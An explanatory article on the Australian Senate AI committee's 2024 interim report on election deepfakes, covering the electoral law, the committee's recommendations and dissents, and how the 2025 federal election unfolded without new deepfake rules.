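# The Australian Senate AI committee's 2024 interim report on elections and democracy

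## The Senate inquiry and the law on election deepfakes in 2024

In October 2024 the Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence published an interim report on the risks AI poses to elections. It focused on deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio recordings made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In the main chapter, *Impacts of AI on Democracy* (Parliament of Australia), the committee called it nearly certain that the next federal election, due by May 2025, would attract AI-made disinformation, and it found significant gaps in the law. It made five recommendations, including voluntary labelling codes before that election and a review of possible bans before the following one. Australia has still not settled the questions the report raised. The government's formal reply is dated March 2026 (Australian Government,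 2026), and a few months later another parliamentary committee was still calling for further work on generative AI in electoral material (The Southern Wire, 2026).

### The committee and its early report

A Senate select committee is a small group of senators the Senate appoints for a single inquiry. It can invite written submissions, question witnesses at public hearings and recommend changes. It cannot make law, and the government does not have to adopt its recommendations.

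The Senate created this committee on 26 March 2024. Senators Tim Ayres of the governing Labor Party, David Shoebridge of the Greens and the independent David Pocock sponsored the motion, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Procedural Information Bulletin No. 380* (2024). The opposition Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties, had wanted its own version of the inquiry. Coalition senator James McGrath complained in a media release that Labor and the Greens had voted down his motion for a joint committee of both houses.

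Elections were a small part of the inquiry. The committee's terms of reference, reprinted in its final report under *Introduction and background*, had seven items, covering matters such as bias, the growth of a local AI industry and the technology's environmental impact. One item was "potential threats to democracy and trust in institutions from generative AI", meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request.

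The Parliament of Australia's *Members* page lists the six senators who sat on the committee in October 2024:

- Tony Sheldon (Labor, chair) and Lisa Darmanin (Labor), who had taken Fatima Payman's place in June
- David Shoebridge (Greens, deputy chair)
- James McGrath (Liberal National Party of Queensland) and Linda Reynolds (Liberal), both of the Coalition
- David Pocock (independent)

Labor held the chair but only two of the six seats, so the government could not count on a majority for any text.

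On 17 September 2024, two days before the committee was due to report, the Senate extended its deadline to 26 November so that members could see how generative AI affected the United States election of 5 November. Waiting until then to publish the findings on elections would have left at most six months before the next Australian election. The committee therefore published its election material first and left the lessons from the American election for the final report. Over the whole inquiry, it took 245 public submissions and held six hearings. Much of the testimony on elections came from the first hearing, in Canberra on 20 May.

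### Section 321D: who approved the message

The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), the independent body that runs federal elections, set out the existing law in its *AEC Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), dated 10 May. Nearly all the law that applied to election deepfakes was in two sections of the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918, and Parliament had written neither with AI in mind.

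The AEC described section 321D as the primary control on campaign communications. The section applies to electoral matter, which is material whose dominant purpose is to influence how people vote in a federal election. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918* (2026), paid advertisements containing electoral matter must carry an authorisation, a statement of who approved them. So must printed items such as leaflets, posters and how-to-vote cards. Other electoral matter needs an authorisation only if it comes from, or on behalf of, a "disclosure entity", a class that includes parties, members of Parliament, candidates and registered campaign groups. A party's online advertisement must give the party's name, its town or city, and the name of the person responsible for the authorisation. Omitting these details or getting them wrong can bring a civil penalty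 of up to 120 penalty units, or $33,000 at the early-2023 rate of $275 a unit.

The stated purpose of these rules is to let voters know who is addressing them and to make that person accountable. Section 321D does not cover whether a message is true or how it was produced. It also does not require an ordinary voter to include an authorisation when posting a political video without paying to promote it.

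### Section 329: misleading a voter about casting a vote

Section 329 does deal with content, making it a crime to publish anything likely to mislead a voter "in relation to the casting of a vote". The offence applies only from the issue of the writ, the formal order that starts an election, until the close of polling. The maximum penalty for a person is three years in prison, a fine of 100 penalty units, or both, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Misleading or deceptive electoral advertisement and other communications* (2023). A person has a defence if they did not know the material was misleading and could not reasonably have known.

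The section's scope depends on its words about casting a vote. In 1981 the High Court, Australia's highest court, considered whether an earlier version of the section covered false campaign claims in general. It held that the words apply to how voters record their choice, not to how they form it. The judges gave examples of what the section would cover: an advertisement telling people to mark the ballot in a way that makes it invalid, a wrong closing time for the polls, or advice to supporters of one party to vote for a candidate who in fact belongs to its rival.

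The fullest modern account is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Garbett v Liu* (2019). At the 2019 election, the Liberal Party put up Chinese-language signs in two Melbourne electorates stating, in translation, that the correct way to vote was to put a 1 next to the Liberal candidate. The signs were purple and white, much like the AEC's colours, and some were right beside AEC signs. The court found a breach of section 329 but let both results stand because, as the election site The Poll Bludger reported, it saw no real chance that the signs had changed them.

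*Garbett v Liu* shows that section 329 is narrow in scope but strict where it applies. A real chance of misleading a single elector can be enough, even if that elector is naive or gullible. The judges reasoned that the scope is narrow because politics needs robust argument, and because partisans will disagree about what is misleading in ways that a court can hardly resolve. They noted that Parliament had outlawed misleading statements in political debate more broadly in 1983, in a law that lasted one year.

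### One fake leader, two scripts

Suppose a party uses AI to make a video in which a rival party's leader announces a plan to cut the age pension. The leader never said this, but the party pays to run the video online two weeks before polling day.

Because the video is a paid electoral advertisement, section 321D requires the party to put its name, town and responsible official on it. The party does so, and no rule obliges it to add that the footage is artificial. Section 329 is in force by this date, but the courts have held since 1981 that it does not cover material that misleads voters about whom to choose, as this video does. The pension video is therefore lawful under the Electoral Act. Tom Rogers, the Electoral Commissioner, confirmed the point to the senators, saying of misinformation in campaign material, "If it's authorised, it's currently lawful" (InnovationAus, *Australia not equipped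 to handle deepfake electoral threat*, 2024).

The leader could still sue privately under intellectual property or tort law. The Parliament of Australia's chapter cites the legal scholar Andrew Ray, who thinks such lawsuits are inadequate because anyone can upload a deepfake again after a court has dealt with one copy. He wants a continuing injunction against republication and a power to compel a public correction.

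If the same fake leader instead tells supporters to put a 1 beside their candidate and leave the other squares blank, section 329 clearly applies. Ballots for the House of Representatives need a number in every square, so voters who followed this advice would lose their vote. The video is still properly authorised, so the AEC still has no grounds to act under section 321D. But it can now ask the party to withdraw the video, seek an injunction in the Federal Court, or refer the matter to the federal police. A candidate can also seek an injunction. The video would be just as unlawful if an actor had played the leader without any use of AI.

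Small changes in the facts can change which sections apply. If the party had released the ballot video a week before the writ was issued, section 329 would not have covered it. Neither section would have applied if an unaffiliated voter had posted the pension video for free.

### What Tom Rogers wanted, and what he did not

Rogers wanted more help with videos of the ballot kind and no part in judging videos of the pension kind.

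The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) told the senators in its *Opening Statement* (2024) of 20 May that it had neither the legal tools nor the technical capability to deter, detect or adequately deal with false AI content about the election process. It named content about where to vote, how to cast a valid vote, and why the voting process might not be trustworthy.

During a campaign, section 329 plainly covers fake instructions on where and how to vote. It is much less clear whether it covers a fake video of officials stuffing ballot boxes, since a voter who believed the video could still fill in the ballot correctly. The AEC pointed out in its submission that, because the law did not require AI material to be labelled, the commission would depend on others to identify it. It would also depend on platforms to remove it, and Rogers said that since the 2022 election social media companies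 had become less willing to take down content, including threats against his staff.

Rogers told the hearing that the job of judging the truth of political claims should go "somewhere else – may I say, anywhere else". He saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if the commission had to enforce laws about truth or disinformation beyond the voting process. The worry is serious because the AEC also counts the votes and declares the winners. If it had ruled during the campaign that one party's advertisement was a lie, that party's supporters would have had a reason to distrust the count. South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory already have laws against false political advertising, so a prohibition is possible in Australia, but Rogers objected to having the AEC enforce it.

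He offered alternatives, including a national digital literacy campaign, new legislation, voluntary and mandatory codes for technology companies, voluntary codes of conduct for parties and candidates, and compulsory watermarking of AI-generated electoral content (a signal in the file or on the screen that AI made it). AAP's *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads* reports that he asked for a clear warning on all AI-generated election material. He rejected a blanket ban on AI in campaigns as impractical and very hard to enforce.

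Meanwhile, without new powers, the AEC was checking whether chatbots such as Meta AI gave false answers about Australian elections, according to iTnews' *AEC checks Meta AI's handling of election questions*. It also ran an advertising campaign, "Stop and Consider", that urged voters to check their sources, at a cost of two cents per elector. Rogers said that about a fifth of the community recognised the campaign and that many of those people reported reading online information differently afterwards. These results are somewhat encouraging, but they are self-reported and do not show whether people got better at spotting fakes.

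### The cases from overseas

The senators had no Australian federal election with convincing deepfakes to study, so they relied on examples from other countries. Three of the incidents in the evidence show how much the threats can vary.

In January 2024, voters in the US state of New Hampshire received an automated phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to skip the primary election. In Slovakia, a September 2023 audio clip on Facebook seemed to capture the party leader Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová discussing illicit election tactics. Both immediately challenged the recording, which later turned out to be synthetic. In Indonesia, before the February 2024 election, a video circulated of the late former president Suharto endorsing his old party.

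Of the three, the Biden call is the closest to what section 329 covers because it was meant to stop people from voting, but an Australian court would still have to find that it misled them about casting a vote and did not merely discourage them. The Slovak clip attacked a politician's character, so the section would not cover it. A Suharto-style endorsement would be as lawful as the pension video if an Australian party paid for it and put its name to it. The Slovak case also shows that a prompt denial may achieve little when time is short. Ray likewise argued that in Australia, where many people vote early, a deepfake that appears during early voting or just before election day can reach voters before its victim can answer.

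These incidents show that people were making political deepfakes in several countries and that some were convincing enough to need rebutting. They are much weaker evidence that deepfakes change election results.

### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea had gone furthest in legislating. In December 2023 it amended its Public Official Election Act to ban making, editing, distributing, screening or posting deepfakes for election campaigning in the 90 days before a poll. The ban was in force for the general election of 10 April 2024.

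Such a law would cover the pension video, whether or not it was authorised. It would also spare the regulator part of the task Rogers feared. An official would have to establish that the video was an AI fake made for campaigning, but not what the rival party really planned for the pension. The official would still need a way to tell that AI had made the video, which Rogers said the AEC lacked.

Edward Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, told the committee on 21 May that the Korean approach had effectively three elements: a change in the law, resources for the regulator to enforce it, and a working relationship with social media companies close enough to get unlawful material taken down fast. Australia in 2024 had no equivalent law, and copying the Korean ban would have supplied only the first element. On Rogers's evidence, Australia had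 no technical capacity to enforce such a law. It did have working relations with the platforms, but those were getting harder.

Reports from South Korea put the number of violations at 388, a figure that appears repeatedly in the Australian evidence and can support opposite conclusions. The committee wrote that the authorities had identified the 388 items and had them taken down, which suggests the ban worked. InnovationAus presented the same items as material published despite the ban.

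The figure doesn't show which of these readings is right, because it counts only the deepfakes the authorities found. It doesn't show how many they missed, or how many more people would have made without the law. It also counts every fake equally, whether millions of people saw it or only a handful, and whether it was a malicious forgery or a crude joke. Judging the effect on voters would require knowing who saw each item before it was removed, whether they believed it, and whether it changed their vote. The committee cited no such figures for South Korea.

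## What the committee recommended and where its members disagreed

The committee recommended starting with voluntary codes and leaving any ban until after the 2025 election. Four of its six members published objections. The two Coalition senators were concerned about free speech, while David Shoebridge of the Greens and the independent David Pocock wanted an immediate ban.

### From a "near certainty" to voluntary codes

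In the Parliament of Australia chapter, the committee starts its reasoning with the overseas cases and its forecast that AI disinformation was a "near certainty" at the coming election. The forecast covers only attempts, and the committee did not estimate how many voters would believe the fakes or change their vote.

The committee then turned to gaps in the law, some of which the government was already trying to fill. In August 2024 Parliament had strengthened the offences against sexual deepfakes. In September the government had proposed binding duties, called "mandatory guardrails", for AI in high-risk settings, and had introduced a bill giving digital platforms new duties on misinformation and disinformation. Since 2022 it had been planning truth in political advertising laws, which prohibit inaccurate and misleading statements. In January 2024 it had also promised to work with industry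 on options for voluntary labelling and watermarking, an idea the committee took up in its first recommendation.

Some witnesses wanted the AEC to police AI content in campaigns. The committee was "unconvinced of the desirability and effectiveness" of giving it that job and relied on Electoral Commissioner Tom Rogers's warning about the AEC's neutrality.

The committee accepted that a ban could be effective in Australia, but thought there was "likely insufficient time" to design one properly, consult on it and enact it. South Korea had passed its ban only months before an election, but the committee was concerned about whether Australia could do it well that quickly. It wanted consultation, public education, enough notice and broad support across the parties. The Coalition's dissent suggests that cross-party support would have been hard to get. The committee also pointed out that fakes could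 come from candidates, lobby groups, lone individuals or foreign actors, and that it is hard to establish where a fake came from and what its maker intended.

### The five recommendations

The list in Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024) comes to this:

1. Ahead of the next federal election, the government should implement "voluntary codes relating to watermarking and credentialling of AI-generated content".
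2. The government should thoroughly review possible rules for AI-generated political or electoral deepfakes, "for legislative response prior to the election of the 49th Parliament of Australia". The options should include mandatory codes for AI developers and for publishers, including social media platforms, and bans on producing or spreading political deepfakes during election periods.
3. Laws restricting the production or spread of AI-generated political or electoral material should "complement rather than conflict with" the mandatory guardrails, the new misinformation and disinformation reforms, and the foreshadowed reforms on truth in political advertising.
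4. The government should ensure that the mandatory guardrails "also apply to AI systems used in an electoral or political setting".
5. The government should examine ways, including education, to improve AI literacy among Australians, including parliamentarians and government agencies, particularly for elections.

Recommendation 2 set a deadline for the law, "prior to the election of the 49th Parliament", but none for the review. The 47th Parliament was sitting when the committee reported, and the May 2025 election chose the 48th, so the deadline falls before the election due by 2028. Information Age's *Misinformation in federal election a near certainty* reported this correctly, but other coverage did not. InnovationAus' *Inquiry stops short of election ban on AI deepfakes* placed the review before May 2025, and Dudley-Nicholson's *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* put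 the election of the 49th Parliament in 2029.

Recommendation 4 is broader than the European rule the committee quoted in support of it. The European Union's AI Act counts a system as high-risk if its intended use is to influence an election or how people vote. Developers do not build general image generators for that purpose, though anyone can use one to make a fake image of a candidate. Recommendation 4 applies to systems based on where people use them, so it could cover these generators. It could also cover AI tools for campaign logistics, which the European rule excludes.

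Recommendation 5 drew on evidence such as the Australian Library and Information Association's estimate that about 30 per cent of adults have low digital literacy. Education is more likely to teach people to check a source than to spot a fake by eye because, as the committee noted, people are less likely to recognise AI content as it improves.

### How watermarks and credentials work

A watermark that identifies AI content can be a visible label or an invisible pattern, such as tiny changes spread across an image's pixels. People do not notice the invisible pattern, but a matching computer program can detect it. If the program finds no pattern, the image could be genuine, or it could come from a tool that adds no mark.

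Credentialling attaches to a file a record of its history. The software company Adobe told the senators about Content Credentials, an open standard developed by a body it helped to found. The record can include the creator's name, the date and the tools used, and is meant to travel with the file so that viewers can see where it came from and what has happened to it. A news photographer could use it to vouch for a real picture, which an AI watermark cannot do.

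An invisible watermark would help voters spot the fake pension video only if its makers used a tool that adds one, the watermark survived any attempt to remove it, and the platform both scanned for it and told viewers the result. The evidence to the committee suggested that any of these steps could fail. Bad actors can remove a watermark or choose a tool that never adds one, and casual viewers can't see a watermark that survives.

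The Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, supported watermarking but warned that people might create false watermarks. A false watermark on a genuine recording could help a politician deny something they really said. The ABC, the public broadcaster, similarly told the committee that wrongdoers could dismiss true accusations as fake news once the public had grown sceptical of all information.

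The companies' systems were at different stages. Google was committed to embedding watermarks in what its AI products made, Microsoft was "actively exploring" the method, and Amazon called its technology "incomplete". Google also said it relied on context or information from the creator, rather than watermarks, to identify AI content within its products. Meta might visibly label content that carried a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Whether voters were warned about AI content would therefore often depend on a platform's judgement or a creator's honesty.

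The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology, an engineers' group, made a more ambitious proposal to ask legitimate creators to mark their work and gradually press platforms to exclude or demote material that fails authentication standards. This would deal with tools that add no mark, because a missing mark would count against a file. But it could also hide a genuine video filmed by a bystander whose old phone adds no mark.

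### Codes the committee itself doubted

The committee was "unconvinced" that voluntary codes would ultimately deliver comprehensive and robust labelling, but they were the only labelling measure it recommended for 2025.

The word "ultimately" partly resolves the contradiction, because a measure can be too weak to rely on permanently and still be worth having for one campaign. The committee thought that companies' existing voluntary efforts were "providing some mitigation". But a new Australian code would largely have repeated promises these companies had already made, unless it also required them to report on their performance. In February 2024, twenty-five technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Google also already required election advertisers to disclose AI-generated or digitally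 altered material.

Reset.Tech, a technology policy group, told the committee that nobody compelled platforms to "show their workings" to Australian regulators. Per Capita, a think tank, said the industry's voluntary 2021 code on disinformation had been ineffective. But Recommendation 1 does not mention reporting or penalties, or say who should sign.

A code signed only by technology companies would leave a party free to run the pension video. The Australian National University's Tech Policy Design Centre suggested that politicians pledge to use AI transparently in campaigning, and Rogers told the committee that some countries had voluntary codes under which parties and candidates declare AI content. If every party had signed such a pledge, it would have covered the authorised advertisements that existing law allows, but not foreign or anonymous fakes, because their makers would not have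 signed it.

### A dissent and two sets of comments

Three separate opinions accompany the committee's chapter. The Coalition's James McGrath and Linda Reynolds called theirs a dissenting report, while Shoebridge and Pocock each wrote "additional comments". Dudley-Nicholson of the news agency AAP reported that the report lacked the endorsement of a majority of members, and she described Shoebridge's text as a dissent too.

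Under the Senate's rules, as set out in Parliament of Australia's *Standing and select committees*, members can add a dissenting report or their own conclusions only after the committee has agreed to the main report. A tied vote fails unless the Senate orders otherwise. The two Labor senators could not have carried the text if the other four had all voted against it. A dissent or a set of comments does not show how the senator who wrote it voted.

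AAP's description of the politics is fair, since four of the six senators publicly criticised the report and only the two Labor members accepted it without comment. The titles of the critics' responses are a poor guide to how much each critic rejected. The Coalition's formal dissent opposed one recommendation outright, whereas Pocock's comments went against the committee's whole plan for 2025.

### The Coalition's case

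In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds did not oppose Recommendations 1 and 4 in principle, but reserved their final position until they could assess American policy after the US election. American states were trying different rules, and the senators thought Australia could learn from the results. They welcomed a thorough review under Recommendation 2, but would not support "any rushed legislative response to fit political timelines", especially one that restricted speech. They accepted AI education, provided the government consulted the opposition extensively on its design.

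The two senators "strongly" opposed Recommendation 3. It treats the misinformation bill and truth in political advertising laws as rules that future AI laws should fit around, though it does not ask Parliament to pass them, and the senators wanted neither. They argued that separating truth from opinion and falsehood is inherently subjective, and that voters should do it rather than officials, however independent. They said civil society should hold people to account for false statements. They feared that if limits on speech were rushed, "the cure will be worse than the disease".

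This argument works better against truth in political advertising laws than against a ban on deepfakes. Whether a party's tax plan would hurt families is partly a matter of opinion, but whether its leader said certain words on camera is a question of fact. The dissent does not distinguish between the two. Its warning about haste applies to both, since a badly drafted deepfake law could prohibit jokes and honest illustrations.

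### Two ways to ban deepfakes

Shoebridge, in *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, regretted that the recommendations included no urgent measures for the coming election. The Greens had proposed amending the report to support a temporary ban. It would have run from the issue of the writs until the day after polling, and lapsed when the new Parliament began. It would have exempted parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings, in line with existing exceptions in copyright law. Shoebridge conceded that legislating in time would be a challenge but thought the risk justified the haste.

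He described the target as "unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates". He probably meant videos made without the candidate's permission, but a bill would have had to make that clear. If "unauthorised" meant lacking the party's authorisation statement, the ban would not cover the case he complained about, a fake of the prime minister or opposition leader that carried the statement. The ban as he described it also covered only video, so it would not have applied to a fake audio recording like the one in Slovakia.

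Pocock had been campaigning for a broader ban for months. In May 2024 he and Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, wrote to ministers about AI in election material, according to Chaney's *Democracy at risk* (2024). In September he posted two deepfakes, which Johnson (2024) described in *Pocock makes deepfakes of PM and Dutton*. In the first, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese stands in a Parliament House courtyard and announces a total ban on gambling advertising, phased in over three years. In the second, Opposition Leader Peter Dutton appears in the Coalition party room and promises his side's full support. Neither man had made any such announcement. Johnson noticed a slightly jarring flow to the speech but thought the videos would easily convince many voters.

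Pocock told viewers that the videos were fake. Barton's *Senator renews calls for AI ban in election campaigning* quotes him as saying in the posts, "I can't believe what I've just seen." He called the videos low-budget and warned that someone with malicious intent could do much better. They showed how easily a single office could make a leader appear to announce a false policy, but did not measure how many people would have believed it without the warning. The office of Don Farrell, the minister responsible for electoral matters, replied that the government was considering the AEC's advice and added, "This is not technology that we can stop".

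Pocock, in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, accepted that fakes have a long history and gave examples from a 1934 Loch Ness Monster photograph to a 1995 "alien autopsy" film. What had changed, in his view, was that almost anyone could now make a realistic fake at once and at little cost. He made four recommendations:

- a legal ban on "any generative AI content, in particular deepfake videos and voice clones" in election material before the 2025 election
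- mandatory codes for AI in elections, with a review of the ban and further work on disclosure rules before the following election
- truth in political advertising laws, starting from a 2023 bill by the independent MP Zali Steggall
- a duty on political parties to disclose what personal data they collect, how they will use it and whether it could train AI models

Pocock argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold one more while Parliament worked out proper rules. The committee wanted to settle the exceptions before prohibiting anything, but Pocock preferred to prohibit first, accepting that this would make some harmless uses unlawful for one campaign.

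He also wrote that Reset.Tech, Per Capita and Professor Edward Santow, among others, had supported the South Korean approach. The evidence quoted in the committee's chapter shows less definite support. Per Capita wanted "strong restrictions and guidelines" around the election period, Reset.Tech suggested making AI companies block deepfakes of parliamentary candidates, and Santow explained what the Korean system needed to work.

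### Satire, the Constitution and an enforcer

The committee still had questions about how a Korean-style ban would protect satire and the legitimate use of AI to inform or educate, how it would fit the Constitution, and who would enforce it.

The Greens' list of exemptions addressed satire, though courts would still have had to decide when a realistic fake counts as parody. Pocock's recommendation contained no exemptions. Read literally, it would have covered an AI-drawn background in a leaflet or a party's AI translation of its policies. It could also have covered videos like his own two, which plainly warned that they were fake, if a campaigner had posted them as election material.

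The constitutional question concerns the implied freedom of political communication. The Australian Constitution has no general right to free speech, but the High Court has held that its system of elected government implies a limit on Parliament's power to restrict political communication. VGSO's *The implied constitutional freedom of political communication*, a guide from the Victorian government's solicitors, explains that a law may still restrict such communication if it has a legitimate aim and is generally proportionate to that aim. The aim must also be compatible with representative government. ALRC's *Protections from statutory encroachment* records that the High Court expressly adopted a proportionality test in *McCloy v New South Wales*. Part of that test is whether a less restrictive law would serve the purpose as well.

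Any ban on political deepfakes would burden political communication, so a court would probably have to decide whether the burden was proportionate to the ban's purpose. The Greens' version was short, covered only videos of candidates and had exemptions, all of which would help to defend it. Pocock's would be harder to defend because it also prohibited material that deceives nobody. A challenger to either could argue that compulsory labels would achieve the same purpose with less restriction, and the government could respond by citing the weaknesses of labels that the committee had heard about. The Supreme Court of South Australia has upheld that state's law on misleading election advertisements, which suggests that some limits on deceptive campaigning can survive a challenge. But according to LSJ's *Recapping 2025*, the High Court's 2025 decisions confirm that laws are at risk when they go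 further than their purpose requires and milder alternatives exist.

In their comments, neither Shoebridge nor Pocock said who should enforce such a law. Rogers had refused to have the AEC judge whether political claims were true, and Google's Lucinda Longcroft told the committee that nobody should be able to apply such a law in a partisan way. Researchers at the University of New South Wales pointed to India, where rules on online media had increased executive power and censorship. Courts could handle some of the enforcement, since candidates can already seek injunctions against breaches of the Electoral Act. A candidate would be well placed to testify that they never said the words in a video, but could do little about a clip from an unknown account. Reset.Tech's proposal would instead require AI companies to stop their products from creating deepfakes of candidates. That could prevent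 many fakes, but not those made with freely downloadable models that people run on their own computers.

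## From the report to the May 2025 election

No new law on election deepfakes took effect between the interim report and polling day on 3 May 2025. The government introduced one bill that dealt with them and let it lapse. Voters therefore relied on the existing Electoral Act, an education campaign and voluntary measures by technology companies.

### The final report and Pocock's complaint

The committee had waited for the American election. Within a week of it, the committee's chair, Tony Sheldon, said that AI had had little effect on the result, although people had clearly used disinformation (Muscat, 2024, *Parliamentary inquiry chair says digital platforms need to be accountable for disinformation*).

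The final report followed in late November with 13 recommendations. According to Muscat (2024), *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*, its main calls included economy-wide laws for high-risk AI and more consultation with creative workers about technology companies' use of their work. None of the 13 was specifically about elections, and the American vote had not led the committee to change its advice. When the Australian Government later sorted the recommendations by subject, it listed only the five from the interim report and one of David Pocock's under elections.

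In his comments on the final report, Pocock supported the chair's recommendations but wanted some to go "further, faster". With Parliament entering its last sitting week of the year, he complained that the government had acted on neither of the first two interim recommendations. As evidence on Recommendation 1, which concerned voluntary labelling codes, he said that "no such legislation has been introduced". That is an odd test, because companies and parties can adopt a voluntary code without legislation. For Recommendation 2, the review of possible bans, the committee had allowed until the election due by 2028.

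A bill on deceptive election material was already before the House of Representatives. Pocock wanted the government to give it priority and amend it to ban AI in electoral matter before the coming election.

### A ban that could not start before 2026

That bill was the Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024, which the government introduced on 18 November. It had two main parts. The first prohibited authorising electoral material that was "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", including deepfakes. The second required a statement on material created or modified with digital technology. Brookes (2024), in *Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026*, reported that this requirement covered material substantially or entirely made or changed by the technology, even if it deceived nobody. AI was only one example of such technology, so heavily edited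 photos could also have needed a statement.

The prohibition covered material presented as factual, and applied only to advertisements and campaign material that already needed an authorisation. The bill exempted opinion, satire, art, education, professional news and private communications, which addressed some of the Coalition's objections to truth in political advertising laws.

A new panel of 15 people, led by a retired Federal Court judge, would have decided whether material broke the rules. The panel would have belonged to the AEC but acted independently of it, in an attempt to keep the officials who count the votes out of disputes about whether claims were true. For the fake pension video from the first section, the panel would have had two days to make an initial decision and could then have asked the party to correct or remove the video. If the party refused, the panel would have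 had to go to the Federal Court, where penalties could reach $330,000.

Although two days is quick for a legal process, it is a long time at the end of a campaign. The bill would also have removed the ban on broadcast election advertising in the last three days of voting. A misleading television advertisement first shown on the Thursday could then have run until polling day without even an initial finding from the panel. Early voting makes the problem worse, since 56 per cent of votes at the 2025 election were cast before polling day.

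Nor would the bill have reached an unaffiliated voter who posted the pension video for free, since such a post needed no authorisation.

Brookes reported that the main prohibition would not begin until 2026, so only the labelling duty could have applied in May 2025. Labor and the Coalition voted down an attempt by crossbenchers to send the bill to a committee. The independent MP Zali Steggall said the government did not intend to bring the bill to a vote. Maley writes in *Managing electoral disinformation* that the government never brought it on for debate. The bill lapsed on 28 March 2025, when the House was dissolved for the election, according to the official record, Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024).

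Lack of time does not fully explain this. On the same day in November, the government introduced another electoral bill, with new caps on donations and campaign spending. Parliament passed that bill in February 2025, and some of its changes took effect before the election, as the Australian Electoral Commission's *2025 federal election report* (2025) records.

### The misinformation bill

A separate bill dealt with digital platforms. According to Parliament of Australia's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024), it would have placed duties on them over content that was verifiably false or misleading and reasonably likely to cause serious harm. It would also have given more powers to the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the media regulator.

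The bill passed the House with crossbench support, but the government could not find a majority in the Senate and abandoned it in late November 2024. In a statement titled with the bill's name, the Australian Government accused the Coalition of partisanship, pointing out that the Coalition had also promised safeguards when in office.

By polling day, the misinformation bill and the truth in political advertising rules had failed, and the mandatory guardrails were still only a proposal. Recommendation 3 therefore had no new laws for AI rules to fit around, and Recommendation 4 had no guardrails to extend to elections.

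### A letter in place of a code

There is no sign that an Australian code on watermarking or labelling election material existed by polling day. In its campaign guidance, *AI & elections*, the Australian Electoral Commission told parties that they could disclose their use of AI with a simple message but were not required to. The guidance mentioned two international industry efforts, the February 2024 accord on deceptive election content and the group developing technical standards for the history of media files, but no Australian equivalent.

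The government issued two pieces of general guidance on AI, neither of which was an election code. It released a voluntary AI safety standard for organisations in September 2024, a month before the interim report, and a guide for businesses on telling people about AI-generated content in December 2025, seven months after the election.

The closest substitute was a set of letters the AEC sent in late 2024 to eight signatories of the 2024 accord (X, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Adobe). The accord covered that year's elections, so the AEC asked whether the companies' commitments extended to the 2025 Australian election. All but one replied, describing their continued commitment and how their work would apply. The AEC could cite these replies in discussions with the companies but had no means of enforcing the commitments.

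### The AEC's campaign

The Australian Electoral Commission still had no powers aimed specifically at AI. It trained its communications staff to recognise AI content, kept working with the platforms, and expanded its "Stop and Consider" campaign.

The advertising ran from 30 March to polling day. It now included a reminder that AI makes false information easy to create, and the AEC repeated the messages in an official guide delivered to more than 11.8 million households. The AEC counted more than 93 million completed views of its video advertisements, but that total covers all its election advertising, including reminders to enrol and instructions on filling in the ballot. A set of digital literacy videos on the AEC's website drew about 60,000 views, roughly one for every 300 enrolled voters.

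The AEC also listed reasons to be sceptical of political content, such as an unknown source, an altered appearance, a person acting out of character, or the fact that the content "does not contain any labels or warnings". Labels were not required, though, so voters could infer very little from a missing one. Honest footage would usually lack a label, and a fake could lack one too.

Its advice on authorisation was more concrete. An election robocall must begin with an authorisation message, whether the voice is human or AI-generated. A social media account that posts a campaign image must show the authorisation. That leaves a gap, because anyone can copy the image to another account without the authorisation.

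The AEC checked chatbots' answers and asked the chatbots' makers to direct users to its website. It added OpenAI to the companies it dealt with regularly. When it found posts that appeared to break the Electoral Act or a platform's own rules, it referred them to the platform, and most platforms responded quickly. The AEC's experience with the platforms was better than Tom Rogers's evidence in 2024 had suggested it might be.

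The AEC publicly corrected false claims about the voting process in its Disinformation Register, an online list that sets each claim beside the facts. The register had nine entries by the end of the election. They included a claim that six million ballots were missing and a video said to show an official erasing votes marked in pencil, according to Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions*. The register leaves out false claims about candidates and policies, so the low number of entries does not show how much disinformation circulated.

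Most of the AEC's enforcement work concerned authorisation. Between 2 February and 3 May it reviewed 7,418 communications and found 1,677 breaches. It did not report how many involved AI.

### Cats, action figures and a fake kiss

The parties used AI openly and mostly for jokes. The Liberals, working with the marketing agency Topham Guerin, promoted an ad about their promise to halve the fuel excise as the first "fully AI-generated ad" in an Australian election. Leon and Scully report in *Satire and social media* that the campaign made it with the image and video tools Midjourney, Sora and Runway, and that it attracted little interest. The party disclosed the use of AI in its publicity, but a viewer who saw only the ad would have missed that disclosure.

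On 10 April, Labor posted an AI image of Anthony Albanese as a boxed toy with a Medicare card and a dog. The Liberals replied the same day with a "Broken Promises Edition". Hunter Valley News' *Labor and Liberals post weird AI videos to target young voters* describes another Labor post, an AI video of an injured cat presenting a Medicare card at a clinic. Pocock's proposed ban, read literally, would have prohibited all of these, although nobody was likely to mistake them for real.

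AI also made it cheaper to produce large numbers of ordinary advertisements. The agency Topham Guerin claimed that it helped the Liberal National Party make 465 video advertisements for the Queensland state election of October 2024, more than half of them with AI tools, so that the party could address local issues in many marginal seats. A law against deepfakes would not cover this use of AI.

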